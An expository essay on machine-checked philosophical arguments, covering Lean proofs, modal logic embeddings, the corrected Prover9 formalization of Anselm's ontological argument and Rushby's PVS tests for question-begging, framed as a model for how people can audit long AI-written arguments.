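# Machine-checked philosophical arguments as a template for overseeing AI reasoning

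## What a proof checker establishes and what it leaves to the reader

Computational metaphysics studies philosophical arguments using the theorem-proving programs that mathematicians and engineers use. A researcher translates an argument's premises and conclusion from prose into a formal logic, and a program then searches for a proof or checks one that somebody has written. The idea predates computers. *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction* (Benzmüller, 2017) recounts how Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) imagined a universal formal language and a method of calculating in it, so that two philosophers in dispute could take up their pens and say "Let us calculate".

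Since 2011 logicians have carried out part of that plan on ontological arguments, which try to prove from concepts alone that God exists, and on a few other proofs in metaphysics and ethics. The programs determined whether the conclusions follow from the premises, and exposed faulty translations, contradictory axioms and premises that assume the conclusion. They could not determine whether the premises are true. The same limit applies to long arguments that AI systems write, and it matters to the auditor, the person who must decide whether to accept an argument.

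### Valid and sound arguments

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* illustrates the difference with this argument: every toaster is made of gold, everything made of gold can travel through time, and so every toaster can travel through time. The argument is valid because its conclusion follows from its premises, but it is unsound because the premises are false, so it gives no reason to believe the conclusion.

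Most logicians hold that an argument's validity depends only on its form, which is what remains after replacing the words for particular things and properties with letters. An argument can therefore be invalid even when its premises and conclusion are all true. During John Paul II's papacy, it was true that he lived at the Vatican, that every pope lived there, and that he was a pope. But the first two claims don't entail the third, because an argument of the same form would make the Earth a basketball on the grounds that it is round and every basketball is round. An auditor who finds a flaw in an argument has refuted that argument but has not shown that its conclusion is false.

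### Provers, proof assistants and model finders

An automated theorem prover, such as Prover9, LEO-II or Vampire, is a program that takes premises and a conjecture and searches for a proof by itself. If the search succeeds, the conjecture follows from the premises. If the prover runs out of time, the question stays open, because provers often miss proofs that exist. In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) ran six provers on 294 theorems from versions of an ontological argument by the logician Kurt Gödel. All 294 have machine-checked proofs, but the six provers together proved only 232 when given a minute for each theorem.

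A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written by a person or another program. The most relevant ones here are Isabelle/HOL, PVS and Lean 4. In Lean, a statement is a type, roughly a category of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The Lean project's tutorial explains that checking a proof therefore means checking that a piece of code has the right type. The kernel, a small trusted part of the proof assistant, does this and accepts or rejects each step. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, explains that keeping it small and separate lets users have convenient notation and elaborate proof-writing commands, while anyone can extract the finished proof and verify it without trusting those features.

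Model finders such as Nitpick and Mace4 look for a situation in which all the given statements are true, usually by trying small finite situations. If an auditor enters the premises and the program finds such a situation, the premises are consistent. If the auditor enters the premises together with the denial of the conclusion and the program finds one, the conclusion does not follow from the premises. A search that finds nothing proves neither consistency nor inconsistency.

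Researchers normally combine these tools. In *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013) used Nitpick to verify that the axioms and definitions in the logician Dana Scott's version of Gödel's argument are consistent. They then proved its theorems automatically with the provers LEO-II and Satallax, and formalized the argument again in the proof assistants Coq and Isabelle. They wrote that critical discussion of the concepts, definitions and axioms "remains a human responsibility".

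Accepting even a kernel's narrow verdict requires some trust. According to *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014), a reader must believe in the axioms of the system and of logic, the correctness of the checking program and the hardware, and the honesty of whoever reports the result. The Lean reference manual divides proofs into honest and malicious ones and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. For everyday use, it recommends checking the proof assistant's dependency list, which shows the axioms a proof used and any unfinished steps.

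The manual recommends a tool called comparator for checking suspect proofs. Someone trustworthy first writes a file that contains only the statements to be proved. Comparator then checks whether the submitted statements match that file exactly, including the definitions, whether the proofs use only permitted axioms, and whether several independently written kernels accept them. The result still depends on assumptions the manual lists, including the soundness of Lean's logic, the security of the isolated environment that runs the code, and the absence of human error in the trusted file.

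### A toy argument in Lean

The theologian al-Ghazali (1058–1111) argued that whatever begins has a cause, that the world began, and that the world therefore has a cause. Philosophers know this as the kalām argument, and Reasonable Faith's *Excursus on Natural Theology (Part 8)* presents it in three short lines. Let B(x) stand for "x begins", C(x) for "x has a cause" and u for the universe. With ∀x for "for every x" and → for "if … then", the argument becomes:

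- ∀x (B(x) → C(x))
- B(u)
- therefore C(u)

The proof takes two steps. What holds of everything holds of the universe, so B(u) → C(u). The second premise supplies B(u), and C(u) follows. In Lean the whole argument reads:

```
example (Thing : Type) (Begins HasCause : Thing → Prop) (u : Thing)
    (h1 : ∀ x, Begins x → HasCause x)
    (h2 : Begins u) :
    HasCause u := h1 u h2
```

The names `h1` and `h2` label the premises. The conclusion stands before the sign `:=` and the proof after it: apply `h1` to the universe, then apply the result to `h2`. The kernel accepts it. Now put nonsense in place of the predicates:

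```
example (Thing : Type) (Toaster TimeMachine : Thing → Prop) (moon : Thing)
    (h1 : ∀ x, Toaster x → TimeMachine x)
    (h2 : Toaster moon) :
    TimeMachine moon := h1 moon h2
```

The kernel also accepts this argument, because it treats the argument about the universe and the argument about the Moon as the same theorem. The predicates in both are variables, and according to the Lean tutorial's chapter on quantifiers, expressions that differ only in the names of such variables are equivalent.

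A proof checker does reject arguments with an invalid form. Suppose someone reverses the argument and infers "the universe began" from "whatever begins has a cause" and "the universe has a cause". The same proof now fails, and a model finder can show that no other proof will work by describing a situation that contains only the universe, which has a cause and never began. In that situation both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

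Finally, return to the original argument and add a third premise, that nothing has a cause:

```
example (Thing : Type) (Begins HasCause : Thing → Prop) (u : Thing)
    (h1 : ∀ x, Begins x → HasCause x)
    (h2 : Begins u)
    (h3 : ∀ x, ¬ HasCause x)
    (Anything : Prop) :
    Anything := absurd (h1 u h2) (h3 u)
```

The first two premises together imply "the universe has a cause", the third gives "the universe has no cause" (¬ means "not"), and Lean's `absurd` turns the contradiction into a proof of `Anything`, which can stand for any statement or its denial. The kernel gives no warning, since the argument is valid by the definition above. Its premises can never all be true, so they can never all be true while the conclusion is false. For the same reason, the argument can never be sound. Any two of the three premises are consistent with each other, so an auditor who compared them in pairs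 would miss the problem. In an argument with thirty premises, the contradiction may appear only when five of them are combined.

A premise in Lean can appear in two places, and an auditor has to check both. In the examples above, the premises are part of the theorem's statement. An author can instead declare a premise as an axiom. The final theorem may then show only its conclusion, with the premise appearing in the dependency list. The Lean tutorial shows the danger by declaring falsehood itself as an axiom and deriving 1 = 0 from it in one line.

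### Necessity, possibility and possible worlds

Ontological arguments turn on the words "necessarily" and "possibly", which the toy argument does not contain. These words behave differently from "not" or "and", because the truth of a sentence does not fix whether it is necessarily true. "Dogs are dogs" and "dogs are pets" are both true, and only "dogs are dogs" is necessarily true, to take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic*. Modal logic, the logic of these words, therefore assigns truth values to sentences at possible worlds, each of which represents a way things could be. An accessibility relation R links each world w to the worlds that are possible given the facts at w. The definitions are then:

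- "Necessarily A", in symbols □A, is true at w if A is true at every world accessible from w.
- "Possibly A", in symbols ◇A, is true at w if A is true at some world accessible from w.

Different modal logics make different demands on R. Four of them recur in the study of Gödel's argument.

| Logic | Demand on the accessibility relation | A law that holds in it |
|---|---|---|
| K | None | If □(A → B), then □A → □B |
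| KB | Symmetric: if v is accessible from w, then w is accessible from v | If A, then □◇A |
| S4 | Reflexive and transitive: each world is accessible from itself, and whatever two steps can reach, one step can reach | If □A, then A; if □A, then □□A |
| S5 | Reflexive, transitive and symmetric | If ◇A, then □◇A |

A proof in K works in all four logics because it assumes nothing about R. A reader has to grant more about necessity to accept a proof that needs S5.

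The KB law "if A, then A is necessarily possible" assumes more than it appears to. It is equivalent to the law that if A is *possibly necessary*, then A is true, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "far from obvious". This second law follows from the symmetry of the accessibility relation. Suppose □A is true at some world v accessible from w. Then A is true at every world accessible from v. By symmetry, w is one of those worlds, so A is true at w.

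S4 does not support the inference from "possibly, necessarily A" to "A". A counterexample has two worlds, w and v. Each is accessible from itself, and v is accessible from w, but w is not accessible from v. If A is true only at v, then □A is true at v, so A is possibly necessary at w but false there. An ontological argument that passes from "possibly, God necessarily exists" to "God exists" depends on this step, and anyone who denies that accessibility is symmetric can reject it.

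K also permits worlds from which no world is accessible. At such a world, every statement of the form □A is true, even "necessarily, 1 = 0", because there is no accessible world where A is false. Some formal proofs use this case.

### Running modal logic inside a proof assistant

Most proof assistants and provers have no built-in operator for "necessarily". Benzmüller and his colleagues get round this with a shallow embedding, which runs one logic inside another by defining the first logic's operators in the second. The host is higher-order logic, which allows general statements about properties and functions as well as about individual things. A modal proposition becomes a function that takes a world and returns true or false, and the operators become operations on such functions. In the notation below, "λw." means "the function that takes a world w to".

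- ¬A is λw. ¬A(w)
- A → B is λw. (A(w) → B(w))
- □A is λw. ∀v (R(w,v) → A(v))
- ◇A is λw. ∃v (R(w,v) ∧ A(v)), where ∃v means "for some v" and ∧ means "and"
- A holds outright if ∀w A(w)

As defined above, "necessarily A" holds at w if A holds at every world accessible from w. The box is now an ordinary "for every", which existing provers handle well. For example, the S4 law "if □A, then A" unfolds to "for every w, if A holds at every world accessible from w, then A holds at w". Reflexivity makes w accessible from itself, so the proof takes a single step of the kind in the toy argument.

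The conditions on R are stated as axioms. Benzmüller's 2026 Lean version has one base file for S5 with three axioms (reflexivity, symmetry and transitivity), one for S4 that omits symmetry, and one for K with none of the three. A researcher can move an argument from one logic to another by changing a single import line. Because the axioms have names, a proof's dependency list shows which of them it used. The list gives only an upper limit on what the theorem requires, since a different proof may use fewer.

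A shallow embedding is itself a translation, so it may be wrong. A machine can help a good deal in checking it, because both sides are formal. Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL*, wrote out the full syntax and semantics of a modal logic inside Isabelle/HOL, defined a shallow embedding alongside it, and proved that the two agree on which formulas are valid. Their result covers first-order modal logic with the same individuals in every world. First-order logic does not allow generalizing over properties, which Gödel's argument does. Arguments like his raise a further problem, because the host logic also contains properties, such as "being at world w", that no modal formula expresses. A proof can therefore use more than the intended logic can express.

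### Five questions for the auditor

An auditor who receives a formalized argument has to determine whether the conclusion follows, whether the premises are consistent, whether the formalization is faithful, whether a premise assumes the conclusion, and whether the premises are believable.

A machine can settle whether the conclusion follows from the formal premises, either by checking a proof in the kernel or by finding a countermodel. No program can do this for every argument in logics as expressive as these, so some conjectures stay open, but readers can ask an author who claims to have a proof to provide it.

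Machines can also test whether the premises are consistent. A model finder shows that they are if it finds a situation that makes them all true, and a prover shows that they are not if it derives a contradiction from them. The auditor has to ask for this test because an accepted proof is no evidence of consistency. Lean's core has no model finder, so Benzmüller could not rerun the consistency checks there and recorded Nitpick's earlier results as comments. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the same danger in mathematics, where a theorem may be true but empty because nothing can meet its conditions.

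It is harder to establish that a formalization is faithful, meaning that its formal statements mean what the prose means, because prose is often ambiguous. "If A, then necessarily B" can mean □(A → B) or A → □B, and an argument may be valid on one reading and invalid on the other. In the toy argument, the word "begins" may be ambiguous. People believe that whatever begins has a cause because they have seen chairs and storms begin, and these begin when existing matter is rearranged. If the universe began, it presumably did not begin that way. Someone who thinks the word has two senses will want two predicates, `Begins1` in the first premise and `Begins2` in the second. The kernel accepts the proof with one predicate and rejects it with two, but it cannot check which version matches the English.

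Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that no better tool will close this gap. They adapt a point that the philosopher James Fetzer made about computer programs in 1988. A program can check that a formal statement matches an informal one only if it has a formal version of the informal statement, and somebody must then ask whether that version is faithful. The regress ends only when someone judges that a piece of formal text means the same as a piece of ordinary language. This seems right about proof, but tools can still help. A prover can derive consequences of a formalization, and an absurd consequence may lead the auditor to a mistranslation. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* allows that an AI agent might compare the statement with the claim. The agent's verdict would be one more fallible reading, without the guarantee that a kernel gives.

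Machines can also help check whether an argument begs the question, meaning that a premise assumes the conclusion. This is hard to judge because the premises of every valid argument jointly contain the conclusion in some sense. For example, "Whatever begins has a cause" already covers the universe, if the universe began, and a sceptic may complain that nobody would accept the general claim without having accepted that case. Researchers have proposed formal tests that flag suspicious premises, but whether a flagged premise is a fault depends on what the opponent was willing to accept beforehand.

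A proof checker cannot judge whether premises are believable. Its dependency list can at least show the auditor which premises a proof used, and so which ones need defending. Beyond that, the checker helps little, as the kalām argument shows. The proof is one line long, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmological Argument* reports that John Mackie, Graham Oppy and numerous others hold that no current cosmological argument is sound, while William Lane Craig and Andrew Loke defend the kalām premises.

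AI systems can write arguments far longer than anyone can check line by line. Once a proof checker's kernel has accepted the steps, nobody needs to trust the reasoning of the model that wrote them, and the part left to read can be very short. For ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of proofs and 55.6 kilobytes of statements. Some therefore propose that people check only the statements.

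## Anselm's argument in Prover9: a shorter proof from a faulty translation

The statements can be hard to check even when they fit on one page. In *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011), Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta reported that Prover9 had derived God's existence from only one of the three premises in their version of Anselm's argument. Six years later, they traced the short proof to mistakes in their own translation.

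### The argument in prose and in logic

Anselm of Canterbury (1033–1109) gives the argument in the second chapter of his *Proslogion*. Believers, he writes, take God to be something than which nothing greater can be conceived. The fool who denies that God exists understands these words when he hears them, and what he understands is in his understanding, much as a picture is in a painter's mind before he paints it. Suppose it were in the understanding alone. One could then conceive of it as existing in reality too, which is greater. But then one could conceive of something greater than that than which nothing greater can be conceived, which is impossible. It therefore exists both in the understanding and in reality.

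Oppenheimer and Zalta (1991), in *On the Logic of the Ontological Argument*, follow Jonathan Barnes in finding no modal inference in Anselm's argument, though many philosophers read it as an argument about possibility and necessity. Oppenheimer and Zalta think the argument depends on the difference between "there is" and "exists". They let ∃x mean only that there is such a thing as x, perhaps just in the understanding, and use a separate predicate for existence in reality, here written E(x).

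They also treat "that than which nothing greater can be conceived" as a definite description, a phrase of the form "the x such that …", written ιx. Such phrases cause trouble because they may pick out nothing. In *Computational Metaphysics*, the computer scientist John Rushby uses the stock example "The present King of France is bald" and asks whether it is true, false or inadmissible. Oppenheimer and Zalta adopt two rules. The first is that one must show there is such a thing as the Q before inferring "the Q is P" from "everything is P". The second is that a simple statement is false if it uses a description that picks out nothing, as the one about the king does.

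Let C(x) mean "x is conceivable" and G(x,y) "x is greater than y". Call a thing *unsurpassed*, U(x), if it is conceivable and nothing conceivable is greater than it. In symbols, U(x) is C(x) ∧ ¬∃y (G(y,x) ∧ C(y)). Let d abbreviate ιx U(x), "the unsurpassed thing". The argument has three non-logical premises, meaning premises that the laws of logic do not supply (∨ means "or"):

- Connectedness: ∀x ∀y (G(x,y) ∨ G(y,x) ∨ x = y). Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.
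- Premise 1: ∃x U(x). There is an unsurpassed thing.
- Premise 2: ¬E(d) → ∃y (G(y,d) ∧ C(y)). If the unsurpassed thing does not exist, something conceivable is greater than it.

The derivation takes nine steps:

1. ∃x U(x), by Premise 1.
2. Exactly one thing is unsurpassed. If there were two, connectedness would make one of them greater than the other, and the lesser one would not be unsurpassed.
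3. ∃y (y = d). A description that fits exactly one thing picks that thing out.
4. C(d) ∧ ¬∃y (G(y,d) ∧ C(y)). If there is such a thing as the unsurpassed thing, it is unsurpassed.
5. ¬E(d), assumed for the sake of contradiction.
6. ∃y (G(y,d) ∧ C(y)), from step 5 and Premise 2.
7. ¬∃y (G(y,d) ∧ C(y)), from step 4.
8. E(d), because steps 6 and 7 contradict each other.
9. E(g), where g is the name "God", defined as d.

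The first three steps justify a move that Anselm makes without comment, from "something than which nothing greater can be conceived" to "*that* than which nothing greater can be conceived". But they depend on connectedness, which is a strong assumption. In *Anselm's God in Isabelle/HOL*, the philosopher Ben Blumson (2017) objects that it rules out ties, although two people may well be equally great.

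The name g appears only at the last step because every name in this logic refers to something. An author who introduced "God" at the start would already have assumed step 3. Oppenheimer and Zalta wanted readers to see that the description picks something out because of the premises, not through "a formal device embodied by the very logical set-up".

### What Prover9 proved in 2011

Prover9 works in first-order logic and has no terms of the form "the x such that", so Oppenheimer and Zalta had to remove the description by hand. They introduced a predicate `Is_the(x,F)`, read as "x is the F", and wrote `none_greater` for the property of being unsurpassed.

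The prover works by contradiction. It takes the premises, adds the denial of the conclusion, breaks everything into short clauses and searches for a clash. The clauses appear in *PROVER9's Clausification of the Premises and Conclusion of the Ontological Argument*, and the clash is easy to retrace by hand:

1. `Is_the(g,none_greater)`: God is the unsurpassed thing. The authors entered this line as the definition of "God".
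2. God does not exist. This is the denied conclusion.
3. By Premise 2, something conceivable is greater than God.
4. Whatever is the unsurpassed thing is unsurpassed, so nothing conceivable is greater than God, which contradicts the previous line.

*Artificial Intelligence and God's Existence* (Vestrucci 2022) reports that Prover9's proof used Premise 2, the definitions of "God" and `none_greater`, the principle that the F is F, and a bookkeeping rule about which symbols stand for objects and which for properties. The proof used neither Premise 1 nor connectedness, and it was taken to show that one non-logical premise was enough.

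The trouble lies in the line that looks like a definition. In Prover9, as in the 1991 logic, a name always refers to an object. `Is_the(g,none_greater)` therefore asserts that some object is the unsurpassed thing, which is what the first three steps of the 1991 derivation were there to prove. A Lean version brings the assumption into the open:

```
example (Thing : Type) (C E : Thing → Prop)
    (G : Thing → Thing → Prop) (g : Thing)
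    (god : C g ∧ ¬ ∃ y, G y g ∧ C y)
    (p2 : ¬ E g → ∃ y, G y g ∧ C y) :
    E g := Classical.byContradiction (fun h => god.2 (p2 h))
```

The kernel accepts this proof, which has `god` as one of its two premises. Someone who doubts that anything is unsurpassed can reject `god`, even if it looks like a natural explanation of a word.

### The correction

The philosopher Paweł Garbacz replied in 2012 with a paper called *Prover9's Simplification Explained Away*. Oppenheimer and Zalta (2017), in *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)*, credit him with noticing some of the faults that they now list, and replace the old translation with a new one. They distinguish four arguments:

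| Argument | What it is | Non-logical premises in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A | The 1991 argument, in a logic with descriptions | Connectedness, Premise 1, Premise 2 |
| B | The 2011 translation of A for Prover9 | Premise 2, plus the "definition" of God |
| C | The 2017 translation of A for Prover9 | Connectedness, Premise 1, Premise 2 |
| D | An argument written by hand after a study of the proof from B | Premise 2 |

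One fault in Argument B was that the 2011 translation expressed both "the F is G" and "there is such a thing as the F" with the same `Is_the` formula. These are different claims in the 1991 logic, connected by a law that goes back to Bertrand Russell. Treating them as the same made it too easy for Prover9 to prove that a description picks something out.

The original translation also mishandled identity. In the 1991 logic, "a is the F" is a simple statement, so Russell's law applies to it. The translation used Prover9's built-in equals sign, which does not have the form of a predicate applied to objects, so the law could not apply. The new version adds an ordinary relation, `id`, and an axiom that `id` holds between x and y exactly when x = y.

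The two remaining faults concern the constant g. A person writing out a proof can wait until step 3 to introduce a name, but a prover that works by contradiction receives all its input at once. The short proof from Argument B uses neither the equals sign nor the theorem that had become too easy, so the constant alone is enough to explain it.

Argument C has no constant for God. Its conclusion is that some object is the unsurpassed thing and exists. Premise 2 now runs: if no existing object is the unsurpassed thing, then for any object that is the unsurpassed thing, something conceivable is greater. From this input Prover9 proves the conclusion with all three premises, and the model finder Mace4 confirms that the premises are consistent. Three tiny situations show that none of the premises is idle:

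- A single thing that is not conceivable. Premise 1 is false.
- Two conceivable things, neither greater than the other. Connectedness is false.
- A single conceivable thing that does not exist and is not greater than itself. Premise 2 is false.

In each situation the other two premises are true and the conclusion is false.

### Why one premise is enough in Argument D

Argument D returns to the logic with descriptions and uses Premise 2 in its 1991 wording. Suppose that d does not exist. By Premise 2, some conceivable thing h is greater than d. "h is greater than d" is a simple statement about d, and such a statement is true only if d refers to something. So d refers to the unsurpassed thing, and nothing conceivable is greater than it, which contradicts the claim about h. So d exists.

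This argument is valid, and Premise 2 contains the existence assumption. Suppose the description picks out nothing. Then E(d) is false, so the "if" part of Premise 2 is true. G(y,d) is also false for every y, so the "then" part is false, and so is the whole premise. Anyone who grants Premise 2 has therefore granted that there is such a thing as d, although the premise reads like a harmless conditional.

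Premise 2 of Argument C, by contrast, is true if nothing is the unsurpassed thing, because there is then no object that could make it false. So the 2017 correction removed the constant and also replaced the 1991 premise with a weaker one, since an exact translation of the 1991 premise would still have yielded the conclusion on its own. Oppenheimer and Zalta call Argument C the more faithful rendering of Argument A. It is arguably a better rendering of Anselm, whose conditional begins "if it is in the understanding alone" and so assumes that there is such a thing. According to Vestrucci, Oppenheimer and Zalta later adopted a general premise of this weaker kind, partly to answer Garbacz, and the argument again needs Premise 1 and connectedness. They defend their refined version in *On Anselm's Ontological Argument in Proslogion II* (2022).

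Blumson rebuilt the arguments in Isabelle/HOL and found that Argument D, the one-premise argument, needs an extra premise. In Isabelle, every description must refer to something, so he added a "null individual" for empty descriptions to refer to, and an axiom that no *atomic* predicate, roughly one that expresses a simple property, holds of it. The three-premise argument is valid without any claim about whether "greater than" is atomic. Nitpick found a counterexample to the one-premise argument, but Isabelle verified the proof once Blumson added the premise that "greater than" is atomic. He concludes that the shorter argument has fewer non-logical premises but "more, and more controversial, logical premises".

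He also reports, with some surprise, that no version needs the premise that "exists" is atomic, although philosophers have argued for centuries over whether existence is a genuine predicate. Whether the one-premise version needs it depends on how one reads the conclusion. Without that premise, "exists" may hold of the null individual, and then the formal statement "God exists" can be true when nothing is God.

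### Fewer premises, weaker argument

Using fewer assumptions can make this argument worse, as Ted Parent pointed out in 2015, even though it normally improves a mathematical proof. In Argument A, a reader who doubts that anything is unsurpassed can examine Premise 1 and Anselm's support for it, the remarks about the fool and the painter. In Argument D, the same reader finds only Premise 2, which assumes the point in dispute. Critics go further and charge that Premise 2 is equivalent to the conclusion.

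Parent suggested how a believer might support Premise 2, and Blumson checked the suggestion in Isabelle. It assumes that something exists, that God is conceivable, and that if one of two things exists and the other does not, only the existing one could be the unsurpassed thing. It also requires "conceivable" to be an atomic predicate, which Parent himself doubted. If the predicate is atomic, the largest positive integer is conceivable only if there is one. But people understand the phrase "the largest positive integer" even though no such number exists.

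Vestrucci argues in the religion and science journal *Zygon* that the simplification exposed a flaw in the original formalization. Without Premise 1, nothing justifies the use of the description, and the truth of Premise 2 depends on the conclusion the argument is meant to prove. He quotes Oppenheimer and Zalta's 2011 admission that, as long as Premise 2 lacks independent support, the simplified argument "fails to demonstrate that God exists". He is less persuaded by their suggestion that Anselm reasons as Georg Cantor did in his diagonal proofs about infinite sets. Cantor constructs a new object from a complete list of others, whereas Anselm applies a description to the thing it describes, which is self-reference but not diagonalization.

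Although the 2011 result has been corrected, Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019) still cite it as a success of computational metaphysics, in which Prover9 was used to discover that one of the three premises was sufficient. Argument D makes that true of the 1991 formalization, but the proof Prover9 printed was from Argument B and depended on the constant.

Vestrucci names "the impossibility to cheat" as one of the great advantages of theorem provers, and he is right about the inferences. Prover9's 2011 conclusion followed from its input, and any other correct prover would have given the same result. A consistency test would not have revealed the fault either, because the whole input is true in a situation with one conceivable, existing thing. People found the fault by comparing the input with the argument it was supposed to express, and the 1991 paper had already explained why the name must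 come last. The list of unused premises in the prover's output was also a clue. When a proof succeeds without a premise that the prose treats as essential, an auditor should look for whatever has replaced it.

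## Anselm's argument in PVS: testing whether a premise assumes the conclusion

A proof may also use all its premises and still give a doubter no reason to accept the conclusion, because one premise restates the conclusion. John Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, looked for such premises in formalizations of Anselm's argument. He used PVS, a proof assistant that engineers mainly apply to software and hardware designs, and proposed three formal tests for begging the question.

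### A valid argument with zero in the place of God

*The Ontological Argument in PVS* (Rushby, 2013) begins with Oppenheimer and Zalta's reading of Anselm's phrase as a definite description. PVS accepts a phrase of the form "the F" only after the user has proved that exactly one thing is F. This prevents users from introducing God's existence through a definition, as the 2011 input to Prover9 did.

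Rushby drops the predicate "conceivable" and lets the variables range over beings "in the understanding". Below, x > y means that x is greater than y, E(x) means that x exists in reality, and God(x) abbreviates ¬∃y (y > x), "nothing is greater than x". He has four axioms:

- Connectedness: ∀x ∀y (x > y ∨ y > x ∨ x = y).
- Premise 1: ∃x God(x). There is a being than which nothing is greater.
- Something exists: ∃x E(x).
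- Greater 2: ∀x ∀y (E(x) ∧ ¬E(y) → x > y). Whatever exists in reality is greater than whatever does not.

The first two axioms guarantee exactly one God, and PVS verifies in ten routine steps that this being exists in reality.

To show that the axioms are consistent, Rushby described a situation himself and proved in PVS that each axiom is true in it. In this situation, the beings are the natural numbers, "x is greater than y" means that x is less than y, and "x exists in reality" means that x is less than 4. No natural number is less than 0, so 0 is God, and the theorem that God exists in reality means that 0 is less than 4.

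Rushby thinks this weakens the argument, since its purpose is to compel belief under one interpretation. That seems too harsh, because a reader can reinterpret any formal argument. The toy argument about the universe, for example, also has an interpretation about the Moon. Someone who believes the four axioms with "greater" and "exists" in their ordinary senses must still believe the theorem in those senses. But the axioms constrain "greater" so little that two beings can each be greater than the other.

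### Strict begging

Oppenheimer and Zalta's version has a single premise in place of the last two axioms. Rushby renders it as follows:

- Greater 1: ∀x (¬E(x) → ∃y (y > x)). If a being does not exist in reality, something is greater than it.

Rushby avoided this premise in 2013 because it makes the argument circular, a problem Garbacz seems to have been the first to notice. *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging* (Rushby 2020) turned this observation into a general test. Let C be the conclusion, Q the premise under suspicion and P the other premises. Q *strictly begs the question* if C and Q can be proved equivalent using P. The test includes P because if Q were equivalent to C without it, the other premises would be unnecessary.

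Here P consists of connectedness and Premise 1. Call the one God that they guarantee d. Then C is E(d) and Q is Greater 1, and the equivalence needs a proof in each direction. Greater 1 yields E(d) by the same contradiction as in the 1991 derivation. The proof from E(d) to Greater 1 runs:

1. Take any being x that does not exist in reality.
2. Since d exists, x is not d.
3. By connectedness, either x > d or d > x.
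4. Nothing is greater than d, so d > x.
5. Something is therefore greater than x, as Greater 1 requires.

A reader who has granted P can accept Greater 1 only by accepting that God exists, and the other way round.

A short rearrangement shows where the conclusion is hidden. "If A, then B" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if not B, then not A". The contrapositive of Greater 1 is ∀x (¬∃y (y > x) → E(x)): if nothing is greater than a being, that being exists. The "if" part is the definition of God(x), so the premise becomes:

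- ∀x (God(x) → E(x)). Whatever is God exists.

Premise 1 supplies a God, and the conclusion follows at once.

Greater 1 is about every being, whereas Oppenheimer and Zalta's original Premise 2 is only about the unsurpassed thing, d. Given P, the narrower premise is still equivalent to the conclusion. P implies that nothing is greater than d, so the sentence "if d does not exist, something is greater than d" has a false "then" part and is true exactly when d exists.

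Rushby describes two reactions to the rearrangement. One is that the original wording merely disguised a trivial argument. The other is that it gives some reason to believe the premise, because it appeals to the thought that existing makes a thing greater, whereas "whatever is God exists" makes no such appeal. The second reaction has some force, but it relies on a further claim about greatness, which this formalization omits. The philosopher Douglas Walton saw this difficulty in 1978, when he worried that anyone's reason for believing Greater 1 must be something like Greater 2.

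### Eder and Ramharter's versions

The philosophers Günther Eder and Esther Ramharter published their own reconstructions of Anselm's argument in 2015, and Rushby (2016), in *Mechanized Analysis Of a Formalization of Anselm’s Ontological Argument*, checked the ones that use classical logic. Eder and Ramharter think Anselm's phrase "that than which" refers back to the "something than which nothing greater can be conceived" he starts with, and that he did not intend it as a definite description. He first mentions God's uniqueness in the next chapter, so he is unlikely to have assumed it here.

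Their first version therefore drops connectedness. It keeps Premise 1 and Greater 1, and concludes that some God exists in reality: ∃x (God(x) ∧ E(x)). Greater 1 now passes the strict test. In a model with two beings, neither greater than the other and only one existing in reality, both count as God and the conclusion is true. But Greater 1 is false, because nothing is greater than the being that does not exist in reality.

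Rushby replies that the premise passes only because the theory constrains "greater" so little. He says Q *weakly begs the question* if it becomes equivalent to the conclusion once a mild extra assumption is added to P. Connectedness is enough, and so is the narrower assumption that a God is greater than every other being, which allows ties among those other beings.

An ingenious enough person can always find some extra assumption under which a premise counts as assuming the conclusion, so the verdict depends on whether that extra assumption is plausible and innocuous. Rushby leaves that to human judgment. His examples are debatable because each implies that there is at most one God. If there were two, the narrower assumption would make each greater than the other, and then neither would be God. Eder and Ramharter deliberately removed uniqueness from the argument and could fairly object that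 Rushby has put it back. He could answer that Anselm believed in one God.

Eder and Ramharter are themselves dissatisfied with Greater 1. They want premises that Anselm could have held to be true because of what his concepts mean, but all a reader learns about greatness from Greater 1 is its convenient link with existence. Their second version uses Greater 2 and "something exists" instead. Rushby chose these same axioms in 2013, when he believed they avoided the circularity.

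Greater 2 does pass the strict test, and Rushby found no plausible addition that would make it fail the weak one. While building the proof in PVS, however, he noticed how exactly it fitted the last gap. Premise 1 supplies a God, g, and "something exists" supplies an existing being, a. If g exists, the proof is finished, so suppose that it does not. PVS then displays what remains to prove:

- Given: E(a) and ¬E(g).
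- To prove: a > g.

Replacing the two names with variables gives "for all x and y, if E(x) and not E(y), then x > y", which is exactly Greater 2. PVS can do this generalization automatically. Rushby says a premise *indirectly begs the question* if, after only routine work, it supplies exactly what a key step lacks. Routine work includes unfolding definitions and rearranging "and", "or", "not" and "if", but not choosing an instance when the choice takes insight.

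The test's result depends partly on how someone arranged the proof, and a premise may fit a gap well because its author understood the subject. Rushby later gave a more direct reason for suspicion. Greater 2 implies that if anything exists in reality, then whatever is God exists, because an existing being would otherwise be greater than God. This implication is nearly the rearranged form of Greater 1. Walton pointed out a separate problem with Greater 2, which seems to make a speck of dust greater than Paul Bunyan, the giant lumberjack of American folklore.

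Neither version captures Anselm's main move, which is to compare the thing in the understanding with *that same thing* conceived as existing. Eder and Ramharter's third version tries to do so by quantifying over properties. It assumes a class of greater-making properties and defines x > y to mean that x has all of y's greater-making properties and at least one more. In place of Greater 2 it has a premise called Realization:

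- For any set of greater-making properties, some being in the understanding has exactly the greater-making properties in that set.

Suppose existence in reality is a greater-making property and g is a God that lacks it. By Realization, some being has exactly g's greater-making properties plus existence. This being is greater than g, which is impossible, so g exists.

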